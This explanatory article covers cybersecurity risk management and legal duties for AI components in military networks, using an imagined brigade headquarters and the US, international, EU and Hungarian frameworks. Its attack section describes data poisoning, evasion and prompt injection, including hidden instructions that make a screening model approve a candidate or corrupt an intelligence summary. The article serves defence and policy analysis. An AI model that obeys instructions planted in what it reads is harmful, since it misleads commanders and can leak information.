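# Cybersecurity risk management for AI in military information systems

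## Military information systems, AI components and how their risk is managed

Cybersecurity risk management means identifying what could go wrong with a computer system, estimating how likely and how harmful it would be, and deciding what to do about it. Armed forces manage this risk on their networks by listing required safeguards in catalogues, having testers check those safeguards, and having an official formally accept the risk that remains. They are now adding AI components to the same networks. An AI component is a trained model, with its data and supporting software, that works as part of a larger system. Engineers wrote most of the safeguards for ordinary software, and those safeguards may not be enough for a model.

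A military information system is the computers, networks, software and data that a force uses to command, gather intelligence, supply itself or run its weapons. *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, the main US guide to the subject, applies the term "information system" to weapons systems and command, control and communications systems, as well as smartphones, sensors and even paper-based systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, developed the framework with partners that included the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.

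Kassai (2025) writes in *Cybersecurity Challenges of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Solutions* that armed forces must fit dozens of AI solutions into their information systems, and that some of these solutions only support other systems.

### An invented brigade headquarters

An imaginary brigade of about 4,000 soldiers has a headquarters network made up of a few servers in the back of a truck, about sixty laptops, and radio and satellite links to the battalions below and the division above. Staff officers use it to maintain a shared map, exchange messages and track fuel, ammunition and spare parts. Ordinary software handles these tasks, and three AI components run beside it.

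An image classifier labels each vehicle in photographs from the brigade's drones, for example as "tank" or "fuel truck", and gives each label a confidence score. The labels go straight onto the shared map. A summariser condenses the map labels, patrol reports, messages from neighbouring units and captured documents into one page of intelligence every six hours. It runs on a language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. A maintenance predictor uses engine readings and the staff's planned driving distances to estimate which vehicles will break down in the next fortnight, and drafts orders for parts. Its forecast goes into the next summary.

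Suppose the classifier labels a row of farm trailers on the northern road as rocket launchers. The summariser has no photographs to check this against, so its next intelligence summary reports artillery in the north. The operations staff therefore choose the longer southern road. The predictor forecasts more breakdowns over the longer distance, and six hours later the commander reads that a fifth of the trucks are unfit for the march. The classifier made the only error, although the other two components worked as intended on the input they received. Kassai warns that the failure of an AI capability in a tactical unit can cascade in this way and cause serious disadvantage at higher levels of command. He also insists that security staff examine the host system and the AI together.

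Each of the three components has a model and an infrastructure layer. The model is in practice a large file of numbers set by training. The infrastructure layer is the hardware, cloud service and ordinary software on which the model runs. In the brigade, this means the servers in the truck, their operating system and the database of drone pictures. In its guide to tailoring cybersecurity for AI, DoD (2025) compares this layer to a "security wrapper" that supplies computing power and security monitoring. A model can inherit protection from the wrapper. For example, if the server admits only named users, nobody else can query the classifier or replace its file. But securing the server does not stop the classifier from mistaking trailers for rocket launchers. US rules also treat the two separately, with a formal authorisation for the infrastructure layer and only assessment evidence for the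 model.

### What the risk consists of

Security specialists sort possible harm by three objectives. Confidentiality means no unauthorised reading, integrity means no unauthorised change, and availability means that the system works when people need it. Confidentiality is lost if an enemy reads the brigade's patrol positions, integrity if someone moves a marker on the map without permission, and availability if the servers stop during a march. For AI systems, DoD often puts confidentiality and integrity first because a model depends on its data at every stage of its life. DoD adds that availability also matters where troops need timely information.

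Under NIST's definition, risk grows with the harm an event would cause and the chance that it occurs. An assessor considers four factors. A threat is a circumstance or event that could cause harm, and NIST's examples range from equipment failure and machine error to well-funded attacks. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat take effect. Likelihood is the chance that the threat takes effect, and impact is the harm that would result.

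For the brigade's summariser, the threat might be an enemy intelligence unit that plants false papers for patrols to find. The vulnerability is that the summariser takes in captured documents unchecked. The staff might judge the likelihood moderate and the impact high, since the commander plans from the summary. They then look for controls, which NIST (2024) defines as countermeasures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. One control would be to have an analyst compare every claim in the summary with its source, which makes it less likely that a false claim gets through. Another would be to give the summariser no means of sending messages, which limits the damage when one does. A tired analyst may still miss a false claim, so some risk remains. Someone has to accept this residual risk or switch the summariser off.

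### The seven-step cycle

NIST arranges this work in a cycle of seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. Its *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024) assigns the tasks in each step to named roles.

Preparation begins with the head of the organisation, who appoints a senior official for risk and sets a risk strategy, including how much risk the organisation will tolerate. The system owner, who is responsible for one network, lists what needs protection, identifies the types of information on the network and carries out a first risk assessment. The authorising official, who will later accept the remaining risk, draws the authorisation boundary around everything that one decision to operate will cover. In the brigade, the difficult decision is whether to include the contractor's cloud, where engineers retrain the classifier every few months.

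Categorising a system means rating it by the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. The system owner does this with the information owner, who is responsible for a particular body of data. They rate each type of information against each of these three objectives, and the highest individual rating, the "high water mark", becomes the overall rating. For example, a brigade's vehicle-washing rota rates low on all three, but its patrol positions rate high for confidentiality, so a network that holds both rates high. US defence systems follow a separate instruction for this step, CNSSI 1253. The authorising official approves the rating or sends it back. An AI system's rating can become outdated, and DoD recommends that teams review the system's outputs as it develops to see whether it needs a new rating. For example, a summariser can combine twenty harmless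 reports into one page that would be valuable to an enemy.

The system owner then selects controls from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. The owner usually tailors the standard set, adding, removing or adjusting controls to fit the system, and records the reasons in a security plan. A system can also inherit controls from outside. For example, a division might run one log-in service for every brigade under it. The authorising official approves the final set, including the tailoring. In the implementation step, the owner works with engineers and administrators to put the controls in place and document how each one works.

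Next, a control assessor checks whether each control is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired result. The authorising official decides how independent this assessor must be. On a low-impact system, the network's own security officer may do the assessment. The owner fixes any problems the assessor finds or enters them in a plan of action with dates.

For authorisation, the system owner assembles the evidence in a package. The authorising official reviews it, consults the senior risk official and decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. If it is, the official issues an authorisation to operate, sometimes with conditions or an end date. A designated representative may do nearly all of the authorising official's work, but NIST does not allow anyone to delegate the acceptance of risk, so one named person must accept the risk of errors by the brigade's classifier.

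Monitoring lasts for as long as the system runs. The system owner assesses the risk of every change and reports regularly, and the authorising official judges whether the risk is still acceptable or whether a change calls for a new authorisation. NIST expects teams to go back to earlier steps when the risk or the system's functions change. This could happen often in a network whose models change every few months.

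In September 2025 the US department, using the name Department of War, announced a replacement for this framework, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. It criticised the old framework for relying on static checklists and manual processes, and promised automated, continuous risk management in five phases. The criticism is fair of how officials had often applied the framework, but less fair of its text, in which NIST already promotes automation and near real-time risk management. The construct keeps the framework's seven steps, so anyone who knows them can follow either version. In the official chart, DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, the design phase contains prepare, categorise and select, and the build, test, onboarding and operations phases each contain one of the other four steps, in their old order. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics,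 reported late in 2025 that the policy was a two-page outline with little detail, and that a government shutdown had delayed the plan for carrying it out. In July 2026 the document library of the department's chief information officer (DoW CIO) still listed the instruction that applies the old framework.

### Attacks on AI components

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines NIST's taxonomy and terminology for attacks on AI. Six classes of attack matter most for a network like the brigade's.

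Data poisoning corrupts training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. If an enemy altered the photographs used to train the classifier, the model might do well in every test and still miss vehicles with one particular marking. This is a loss of integrity, and it happens long before the model reaches the brigade.

Evasion alters an input so that an intact model gives the wrong output. For example, a model might classify a tank as a lorry if the tank is covered with a certain pattern of paint or netting. Evasion also harms integrity, and the attacker needs no access to the network because the brigade's own drone supplies the altered image.

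Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows them. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported an example from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in which hidden text in a job application makes the screening software approve the candidate. A similar instruction in a captured document could compromise the integrity of the brigade's summary. If the brigade turned the summariser into an agent, a system that takes actions through software tools, prompt injection could also threaten confidentiality, because an agent that can send messages can leak information.

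Model extraction means obtaining a copy of a model, or a close imitation, from its outputs or its files. DoD lists "model discovery" and reverse engineering among the threats to AI systems in operation. Extraction directly compromises confidentiality. It may also lead to a loss of integrity, because the attacker can use the copy to rehearse evasion attacks in private.

In training data recovery, an attacker uses a model to learn about the data it was trained on. The attacker may establish only that a certain record was in the training set or, in the worse case, extract whole passages. Both harm confidentiality. Even the maintenance predictor, which may seem the least interesting of the brigade's three models, may contain traces of how ready for war the brigade has been if the contractor trained it on five years of repair records.

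An attacker can tamper with a component, such as a model file, before it reaches the user, or compromise the company that makes it. DoD's list of risks in buying AI includes poisoned datasets, compromised hardware, compromised commercial products and vulnerable cloud or vendor systems. Tampering first damages integrity, but an altered model file can also carry malicious code that runs on the server, which puts confidentiality and availability at risk too.

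Overload is the main threat to availability. DoD warns that attackers can use queries and inputs to increase the resources needed to monitor an AI system, so that the brigade's own defence adds to the overload.

The controls that forces already have work better against some of these attacks than others. Access limits, file-integrity checks and supplier vetting directly address tampering. They also help against much poisoning and extraction, because the attacker often has to reach a file, a server or a company. They help far less against evasion and prompt injection, which arrive through inputs the system needs to be useful, such as a brigade's photographs of a road.

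### Where a model differs from ordinary software

The risk of an AI component is hard to manage partly because a model's behaviour comes from data. To teach a model to recognise tanks, for example, training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model labels most example photographs correctly. Any rule for what a tank looks like lies in those numbers, and nobody wrote it. A reviewer can find the lines of ordinary source code that handle a given case, but a model has no such lines, so testers have to try it on examples, and they can never try them all. Training data therefore needs the kind of protection that software makers give to source code. An approval also becomes outdated sooner because, as DoD notes, AI systems may change during operations through new training data or added models, even if the surrounding program stays the same.

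The maker of ordinary software can usually fix a flaw by correcting the faulty lines of code and sending out a patch, but a flaw in a trained model often has no faulty line to correct. Engineers can retrain the model, filter its inputs or check its outputs. Retraining may disturb other behaviour, though, and the team has to test the whole model again. DoD also wants the model retested after administrators fix a weakness in the infrastructure layer, in case the fix has affected the model.

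Prompt injection is the clearest case. An older attack, SQL injection, puts database commands into a form field meant for a name or address. Programmers learned to stop it by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that language models have no equivalent remedy, because the technology "inherently does not distinguish between the two". Developers can train a model to give priority to real instructions, mark which text is data, or try to detect injected commands, but the NCSC regards all of these as overlays on a system that still does not make this distinction. It prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the resulting advice, which is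 to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks and to recognise that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The authorising official should therefore expect a residual risk that no later patch will remove.

The third difference is that a failure can look exactly like normal output. When a server crashes, its users notice and report it. When the classifier mistakes a tank for a lorry, the label looks the same on the map as a correct one, its confidence score may be high, and the audit log records a successful operation. Security staff who watch for intrusions and outages will see neither. DoD therefore asks for monitoring that detects deviations from the behaviour a model showed after training, but this is difficult because somebody has to know what the right output would have been. Assessment is difficult for the same reason. An assessor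 can check that an access control operates as intended because its specification lists who may log in. The classifier is intended to label vehicles correctly, but there is no complete list of correct labels to check it against.

These are differences of degree. A conventional program for artillery calculations with one wrong sign will also produce plausible but false numbers. Once someone notices the error, however, an engineer can find the sign and correct it.

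### Attack or malfunction

An attack requires an adversary who intends to cause the failure, but the same wrong output can occur without one. Every classifier has some rate of ordinary error, which testers can measure before it is used. Drift develops more slowly, as conditions move away from the training data. For example, the error rate rises when snow falls or the enemy introduces a new type of truck, although the classifier has not changed. A technician may also set a threshold wrongly. DoD lists bias, degradation, drift and configuration error alongside data poisoning as threats to models in use. This is consistent with NIST's broad notion of a threat, so the risk cycle can cover accidents as well as attacks.

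The likelihood of ordinary errors and the likelihood of attacks have to be estimated differently. Suppose the classifier missed 5 per cent of vehicles in testing. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing every vehicle in a column of ten would be 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. That calculation no longer applies if an enemy finds a netting pattern that defeats the classifier and hangs it on all ten trucks. Heavy snow can also break the assumption of independence, since it covers all ten trucks alike, but an enemy can choose to use the netting on the night of an offensive. A test score can support an estimate of how often ordinary errors will occur under conditions like those of the test. The likelihood of an attack depends on what the enemy knows and wants, which accuracy figures don't measure.

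In practice, a brigade sees the symptom before it knows the cause. For example, the classifier it uses on drone images may start missing trucks on a road. Staff can compare the model file with the approved copy, which would reveal tampering after delivery. They can run the classifier on a stored set of test photographs, which would reveal a bad setting but not evasion, or poisoning that takes effect only when a special marking is present. They can also send a patrol to look at the road. If the cause is drift, the usual fix is to retrain the classifier on recent pictures. But if the enemy has been manipulating what the drones see, retraining on those pictures could build the deception into the model. DoD wants the conditions for retraining settled before a model goes into operation. A brigade that has done this at least knows who must rule out an attack before retraining begins.

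## What international law requires of states that field AI-enabled systems

An authorising official accepts the risk of a faulty classifier under national rules, which the state can rewrite. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, is harder for one state to change. It consists mainly of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, their additional protocols and customary law, which is practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it. None of these treaties explicitly requires a state to protect its own weapons against cyberattack, so an argument that this duty exists must rest on older rules.

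Each step of the argument that cybersecurity is part of obeying the law of war has some merit, but together the steps support a narrower duty than that conclusion suggests. A state may use only weapons that it is able to use lawfully, and it must check new weapons for this before it fields them. Commanders who plan an attack must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. If an enemy has tampered with a weapon, it may hit civilians instead of soldiers. On this argument, a state that ignores this possibility has neither checked the weapon properly nor taken the precautions.

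### Weapons capable of lawful use

Most weapons have no treaty of their own. General rules cover them, above all the bans on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. A weapon is indiscriminate if its user cannot aim it at a military target or cannot limit its effects as the law requires.

Poor security rarely makes a weapon indiscriminate. A rifle is not unlawful because a thief could fire it into a crowd, and a missile with a software flaw still goes where its crew sends it until someone exploits the flaw. But poor security can make a weapon indiscriminate when interference is a normal condition of its use. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025) says that a legal reviewer has to foresee a capability's effects in the normal or expected circumstances of its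 use. If a drone takes unencrypted commands over a front where the enemy hijacks drones every day, hijacking is an expected circumstance, and the drone could be found indiscriminate. The ban on indiscriminate weapons therefore covers gross insecurity but not ordinary software vulnerabilities.

### Who must review, and what counts as a weapon

The duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. During the drafting, some states proposed an international body to conduct these reviews, but the idea won little support. Each state therefore reviews its own weapons and need not disclose the result.

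Britain and Hungary are parties to the protocol, but the United States and India are not. Article 36 would still bind them if it were part of customary law, but lawyers disagree on whether it is, according to *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a page from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn. CCDCOE's *Scenario 10* explains that every state must assess a new weapon against the rules that do bind it, which narrows the practical gap between parties and non-parties, but whether the assessment must be a formal review is unsettled. The US Department of Defense conducts formal reviews under its own policy, which it could change without breaking the protocol.

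It is harder to decide whether a military information system is a "weapon, means or method of warfare". One definition of "means" includes equipment that a force uses to control, facilitate or direct hostilities. The brigade's image classifier fits this definition if its labels guide artillery fire. Read broadly, the definition also covers the maintenance predictor, since working trucks facilitate hostilities, but that reading would also cover fuel gauges, which no state wants its lawyers to review. Goussac and Liivoja give the example of AI-enabled vessels built for reconnaissance, which match none of the usual categories.

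They advise states to use a functional approach from the legal scholar Damian Copeland instead of parsing the treaty's wording. Reviewers ask what a capability does and whether international law regulates that function in any way. Under this approach, the classifier needs a review because the law requires attackers to distinguish military objects from civilian ones, and the brigade has given part of that task to the classifier. The summariser needs a review if planners choose targets from its page. The predictor probably does not need one. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks for similar guidance in the criteria that lawyers apply to cyber weapons, which are also code and also keep changing. The functional approach gives more sensible results than parsing the wording, but it is only a recommendation, so a state that leaves decision-support software out of its reviews breaks no settled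 rule.

### Precautions in attack

The duty to take precautions applies whether or not the software is considered a weapon. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions* sets out a general duty of constant care to spare civilians in military operations, with additional duties for people who plan, decide on or carry out attacks. The level of care required rises with the risk to civilians. If a commander knows that someone has been interfering with the drone images but still fires based on the classifier's labels without checking them, the commander has probably breached this duty.

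But this is a duty of conduct, which depends on the state's effort, so a successful hack does not by itself prove a breach. The duty also applies only during "military operations", meaning manoeuvres and other activities that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. An engineer who decided three years earlier to leave the model files open to every contractor was not conducting such an operation. Forces have to build in most security controls at that early stage, when the main legal check is the weapons review. A state may not owe a review, or may have decided that the software falls outside it.

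### What a compromised system can do

An enemy could make a weapon strike the wrong target. *The weaponization of artificial intelligence* describes attacks that can reach any level of an autonomous weapon, including false information about its surroundings or condition, broken communications and changes to its control system. It cites a US defence advisory board that put the most capable attackers, who can spend billions of dollars creating new vulnerabilities, in a separate category.

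The law is less clear about who is responsible for the result. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27* considers whether an enemy who redirects an attack already under way is carrying out an "attack" of their own in the legal sense. If so, an intruder who steers a missile into a market has legal duties towards the people there, and the state that launched the missile will blame the intruder. That state may still have to explain why it fired a missile it knew was easy to redirect.

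Much of what security staff protect has little to do with civilians. An enemy who reads a brigade's patrol positions endangers soldiers, and the law of war does not oblige a state to keep its own soldiers' positions secret. The legal argument based on protecting civilians therefore supports securing the integrity of whatever feeds a decision to attack, and the availability of functions such as the order to abort. It gives little support for confidentiality, except where a stolen model would help the enemy practise evading the system.

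International law requires states to take foreseeable tampering into account when reviewing a weapon and again when planning an attack, but it does not oblige them to install any particular control.

### One review, many versions

Reviewers used to examine a finished object, and *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* points out that the drafters of humanitarian law assumed people understood weapons well enough to predict their behavior. When such a weapon fails, the likely cause is physical damage or a mistake by its user, maker or buyer. A poisoned classifier doesn't fit these categories well, because the operator may have used it correctly on undamaged hardware and the maker may have followed every procedure then in force.

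A trained model makes a system's effects harder to predict even when no enemy is involved. Goussac and Liivoja warn that if nobody can explain how a system turns input into output, it may be impossible to judge its reliability or foresee the consequences of using it. They also observe that armed forces acquire some AI more like a service than a product, because the maker has to keep changing it to keep it safe and useful. A lawyer's approval of the brigade's classifier in March therefore doesn't mean the lawyer has reviewed the version in use in June.

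Some changes to a weapon clearly call for another legal review. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, treats modifying a weapon, like developing or buying one, as an occasion to determine whether its use is legal. Deciding which modifications require a review is difficult. Since 2024 a UN group of governmental experts, the GGE on LAWS, has been drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Under its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text*, states should review changes that have "a significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects.

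That threshold is sensible but hard to apply. Suppose the approved classifier misses 5 per cent of military vehicles and labels one civilian bus in 200 as a troop carrier. After retraining on winter pictures, it misses only 4 per cent of military vehicles but mislabels one bus in 50. The engineers report an improvement, although the error that matters most to a lawyer has quadrupled. Only a test that included many buses would have revealed the increase. The force therefore has to test every version to know whether a change is significant, and that testing is a large part of the work of a new review.

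An enemy's change is even harder to catch. If someone has poisoned the winter pictures, the lawyer reviews the update from the contractor's description, which doesn't mention the poisoning. The experts' draft also has a clause against significant changes to a weapon's mission parameters without human intervention, including changes made through real-time machine learning. The clause would stop a weapon from changing its own task, but it is not aimed at an intruder who changes the task from outside.

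### Proposed ways to keep reviews current

Goussac and Liivoja want states to decide at which points in procurement legal reviews happen, and to set aside staff and time for them, because many forces are trying to buy AI faster. They also want reviewers to use the makers' performance data. Contracts and trade secrets can prevent access to that data, so before signing, a state that expects to review later versions would do well to negotiate a right to see test data. In a 2026 notice on its meeting page, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) describes a report on procurement by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and identifies procurement as the phase in which states specify how people will work with a system, conduct legal reviews and carry out assurance.

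The decision-maker then receives legal advice alongside technical and operational advice. An authorising official can accept a high residual risk if the mission justifies it, but Goussac and Liivoja hold that if lawyers find that normal use would be unlawful, their finding should override any advice in favour of using the system. Often the lawyers will instead approve a system on conditions, for example that an analyst confirms every label before anyone fires. Such a condition belongs in the system's security plan as well as in the legal file, because a control assessor will then check whether the analyst is there.

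These proposals make repeated legal review easier to organise, but they don't specify how large a change must be to require another review. A force that retrains its models every month will need a numerical threshold or a test to decide this.

### What states have published

Requirements for weapon cybersecurity are mostly national. The US risk framework and its control catalogue are public and cover weapons systems, and Congress has added statutory duties. In Europe, national governments set the rules, because the EU lacks exclusive competence over defence and its AI Act exempts purely military systems. According to *Automated regulatory compliance for AI systems in the security domain*, NATO issues guidance rather than binding requirements, but systems that run on NATO's own infrastructure must also meet accreditation and security control requirements. Products also sold on the civilian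 market can face both military and civilian rules.

India's armed forces launched a framework for trustworthy military AI in 2024. In 2025, Brazil sent the UN experts a paper on using an engineering standard for ethically driven robots to build confidence between states. The paper appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). For the 2026 sessions, UNODA lists working papers from only two individual states, Egypt and Türkiye. Goussac and Liivoja also found relatively little public state practice on legal reviews. They would like states to publish how they conduct reviews even when the results stay secret.

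The closest thing to an international statement on weapon cybersecurity is one of the UN experts' guiding principles, which *Weaponssecurity, comply or explain*, a 2021 Leiden University thesis, quotes. The principle lists cybersecurity against hacking or data spoofing among the safeguards for new autonomous weapons, but it is not binding. The December 2025 draft has no cybersecurity clause.

For a while, the draft contained requirements that could have served a similar purpose. A July 2026 version required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The International Committee of the Red Cross argued in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that these requirements, together with a ban on weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, put the existing prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks into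 practice. Some delegations objected, and the chair acknowledged that they did not regard the terms as agreed in humanitarian law or as having a shared meaning, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

The objectors have a fair point about the wording, since a state that promised "reliability" would not know what failure rate it had agreed to. The Red Cross has the stronger argument on substance, because a commander cannot direct an attack at a military target with a system whose choices nobody can predict. But the objectors prevailed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final September text contains none of the four terms and no reference to design and development, the stages at which engineers would have to build security in.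 It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the experts meet, gave them two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The Red Cross also pointed to a resolution, approved by a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. Even a binding treaty might not cover most military information systems. The definition in the GGE on LAWS draft covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, and in the brigade's headquarters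 people still select the targets and fire.

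## Hungary: EU law, national decrees and a method for military AI

International law leaves the choice of security controls to states, so any binding rules for AI on a European army's network must come from the EU or the army's own country. Hungary, a member of both the EU and NATO, publishes its cybersecurity law, including the parts on defence. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems as products, and its NIS2 Directive of 2022 gives important organisations cybersecurity duties, but both exclude most of defence. Hungarian law covers some of what they exclude, but not the systems that commanders use to run operations.

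### What the AI Act excludes

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act if they are marketed, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted by Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, regardless of who markets, deploys or uses it, so a private contractor that trains a targeting model for the army is exempt, as the army itself would be.

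The lawmakers gave their reasons for the exclusion in a recital, an introductory paragraph that guides courts but creates no duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and defence policy is subject to public international law, which the lawmakers considered the better framework for military AI. In practice, the exclusion leaves each government to decide how to regulate military AI.

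Mixed use is harder, and the recital treats it case by case. If the maker of the brigade's maintenance predictor also sells it to haulage firms, the maker must comply with the Act, but the army's own use of the predictor stays outside it. If the army lends its image classifier to the civilian disaster authority to find people stranded by a flood, the Act applies to that use, even if it is temporary, and the authority must make sure the classifier complies. The authority did not train the model and may never have seen the training records, so it could hardly do this during the flood.

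The brigade's summariser might instead move from civilian to military use, if it runs on a commercial language model. According to the recital, as reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, a system marketed for civilian purposes falls outside the Act when someone uses it for military purposes, with or without modification. The army may still benefit from tests and documents that the maker had to produce for civilian customers.

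According to Verfassungsblog, it is doubtful that anyone can reliably separate national security, which the Act excludes, from public security, which it covers. Soldiers sometimes do police work, and a drone classifier used to detect tanks during an exercise and smugglers' vans at the border a week later no longer has an exclusively military purpose.

The exclusion removes a safeguard. Article 15 of the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to address data poisoning and evasion, but no EU rule requires the same for a classifier that only an army uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Its stated purpose was to simplify how the rules are implemented, not to extend the Act to defence. One addition, included in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, concerns the detection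 of bias.

### What NIS2 leaves to the states

*Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2022), known as NIS2, sets minimum duties on risk management and incident reporting. Article 2 excludes public administration bodies that work in national security, public security, defence or law enforcement, and the recitals narrow this to bodies that work predominantly in those areas. An army is clearly excluded, but a weather service that occasionally sends the air force a forecast is still covered by the directive.

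The contractor that retrains the brigade's classifier is not a public body, so NIS2 covers it if it is large enough and works in a listed sector. A state may exempt such a company from certain duties for its defence work, or for services it provides only to excluded bodies. No state has to disclose information if doing so would harm its essential defence interests.

The directive says that states should "strive to ensure" that the excluded bodies reach a high level of cybersecurity, and should support measures equivalent to its own. These provisions are not binding, so an EU member whose army had no published cybersecurity rules would not be in breach.

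### How far Hungarian cybersecurity law reaches

Hungary applies its national cybersecurity rules to defence systems, with some derogations, although the NIS2 exclusion meant it did not have to. Piroska Páll-Orosz's slides on the country's defence cybersecurity authority, *A honvédelmi kiberbiztonsági hatóság a megújuló szabályozásban*, present the exclusion next to the clause of the Hungarian bill that extends the rules to defence. The clause remains in the Hungarian National Assembly's *Act LXIX of 2024 on the cybersecurity of Hungary* (2024), in the version in force since 11 June 2026. MKIK, the Hungarian chamber of commerce, lists the Hungarian Defence Forces among the public bodies that must report incidents. The defence authority keeps a register of systems, carries out inspections and opens proceedings after incidents, as its civilian counterpart does.

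The duties resemble the American seven-step cycle. The head of an organisation must list its systems, put each into one of three security classes ("basic", "significant" or "high"), choose protective measures in proportion to the risk, have them assessed and fix any problems the assessors find. The head also decides whether a system goes into use or stays in use, a decision the authorising official makes in the United States. Hiring a contractor does not shift the responsibility. If the contractor wants to retrain a model in a public cloud, the organisation must first classify the data for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and decide on that basis.

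Some of the act's definitions suit AI better than one would expect of a general law. Its definition of integrity covers unauthorised change, but also requires that data have the expected content and come from the expected source, and that the parts of a system be usable for their intended purpose. A classifier that mistakes a tank under patterned netting for a lorry arguably fails the last requirement, even though nobody has altered its files. The act also requires protection against "all foreseeable threats and risks", which now plainly include data poisoning and prompt injection.

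Other provisions fit AI badly. The act has a separate category for unintentional incidents, but it covers only losses of availability. A classifier that has become less accurate since snow fell is still available, so its errors fall outside that category. The organisation must review a system's class at least every two years, or sooner if a change specified by law affects the system's security. A model retrained every few months could therefore go two years without a review unless retraining counts as such a change. That is a long time in this field. Kassai mentions that NATO bought its Maven Smart System, which fuses intelligence and supports targeting, in six months.

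The larger gap is in section 3, which excludes systems that process classified data and systems "for operational purposes". The second group includes any system that defence bodies use for their military operations tasks, in particular direct operations support, planning, command and situational tracking. In the brigade's headquarters, the shared map is used for situational tracking, the classifier feeds the map, and the summariser supports planning, so all three fall outside the act even if none of their data is classified. The act might cover the maintenance predictor if it ran on a separate logistics network in barracks. In the brigade, however, it runs on the same servers as the map, and the act treats a group of connected devices as one system, so the predictor is probably excluded too.

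Other rules cover part of the gap. Systems with classified data come under the law on classified information. Kassai notes that the National Defence Act of 2021 sets basic requirements for autonomous weapons, which must follow operational rules and allow people to intervene and to understand how they operate. The forces also write their own cybersecurity regulations, sometimes as one long document and sometimes as short principles with detailed procedures. They could voluntarily apply the civilian measures to a command network, and this would be sensible, but the act gives the defence authority no power to check.

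### Decree 7/2024

The measures are in Decree 7/2024, published in the official gazette, Magyar Közlöny, on 24 June 2024. According to Kassai, the decree contains hundreds of security controls, arranged in groups and assigned to the three classes. Annex 3 lists the threats that every organisation must at least consider. Under the act, the requirements get stricter with each class, and a public body has up to two years to implement the measures for any class above "basic". The general framework prescribes no exact method for analysing risk, so each organisation has to choose or devise its own.

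Hungary's National Cyber Security Centre publishes a guide to the risk-management part. The headings of the April 2026 edition, NKI's *Kockazatkezeles* (2026), include policy and procedures, security classification, the weighting of impact levels, risk analysis, supply-chain risk, the use of information from different sources, and dynamic threat awareness. They follow the risk-assessment chapter of the American control catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, almost item by item, so when somebody works out how an American control should apply to a trained model, a Hungarian security officer can often find the matching Hungarian control and adapt the result. None of these headings concerns AI, so the officer has to add the AI-specific part.

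### Kassai's comparison of five fields

In a 2025 study in the Hungarian journal *Hadmérnök*, Kassai tries to supply a risk management method for military AI. The first hypothesis is that organisations can manage the cybersecurity of AI with much the same processes that other regulated fields use, and so can borrow from those fields. The second is that traditional cybersecurity risk analysis is a workable starting point for AI if analysts add AI-specific goals, such as auditability, fairness and safety.

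To test the first hypothesis, Kassai compares EU and Hungarian rules in five fields: data protection, cybersecurity, the resilience of critical services, classified information and AI. For each field, he asks whether an organisation must name a responsible person or unit, manage risk, write its own rules, notify a national authority and report incidents, and whether the rules apply to the Hungarian Defence Forces. The answer to all six questions is yes in every field.

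The comparison found no differences, so it is a weak test, especially since Kassai chose the questions from practical experience. It does show that lawmakers keep using one administrative template. An army that already has a data protection officer and a classified-information officer knows how to appoint someone for AI and give that person reporting duties. This makes the first hypothesis plausible, because that hypothesis concerns organisation. The comparison does not show whether any of the borrowed procedures would stop an attack on a model.

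One of the thirty answers, that the AI Act applies to the Hungarian Defence Forces, is mostly wrong. Kassai knows of the EU exemption for defence but argues that Hungarian legislation covers the military anyway. That is partly true for cybersecurity, though operational systems are a large exception. For AI, he had only draft legislation to work from, and the law that followed does not support his claim.

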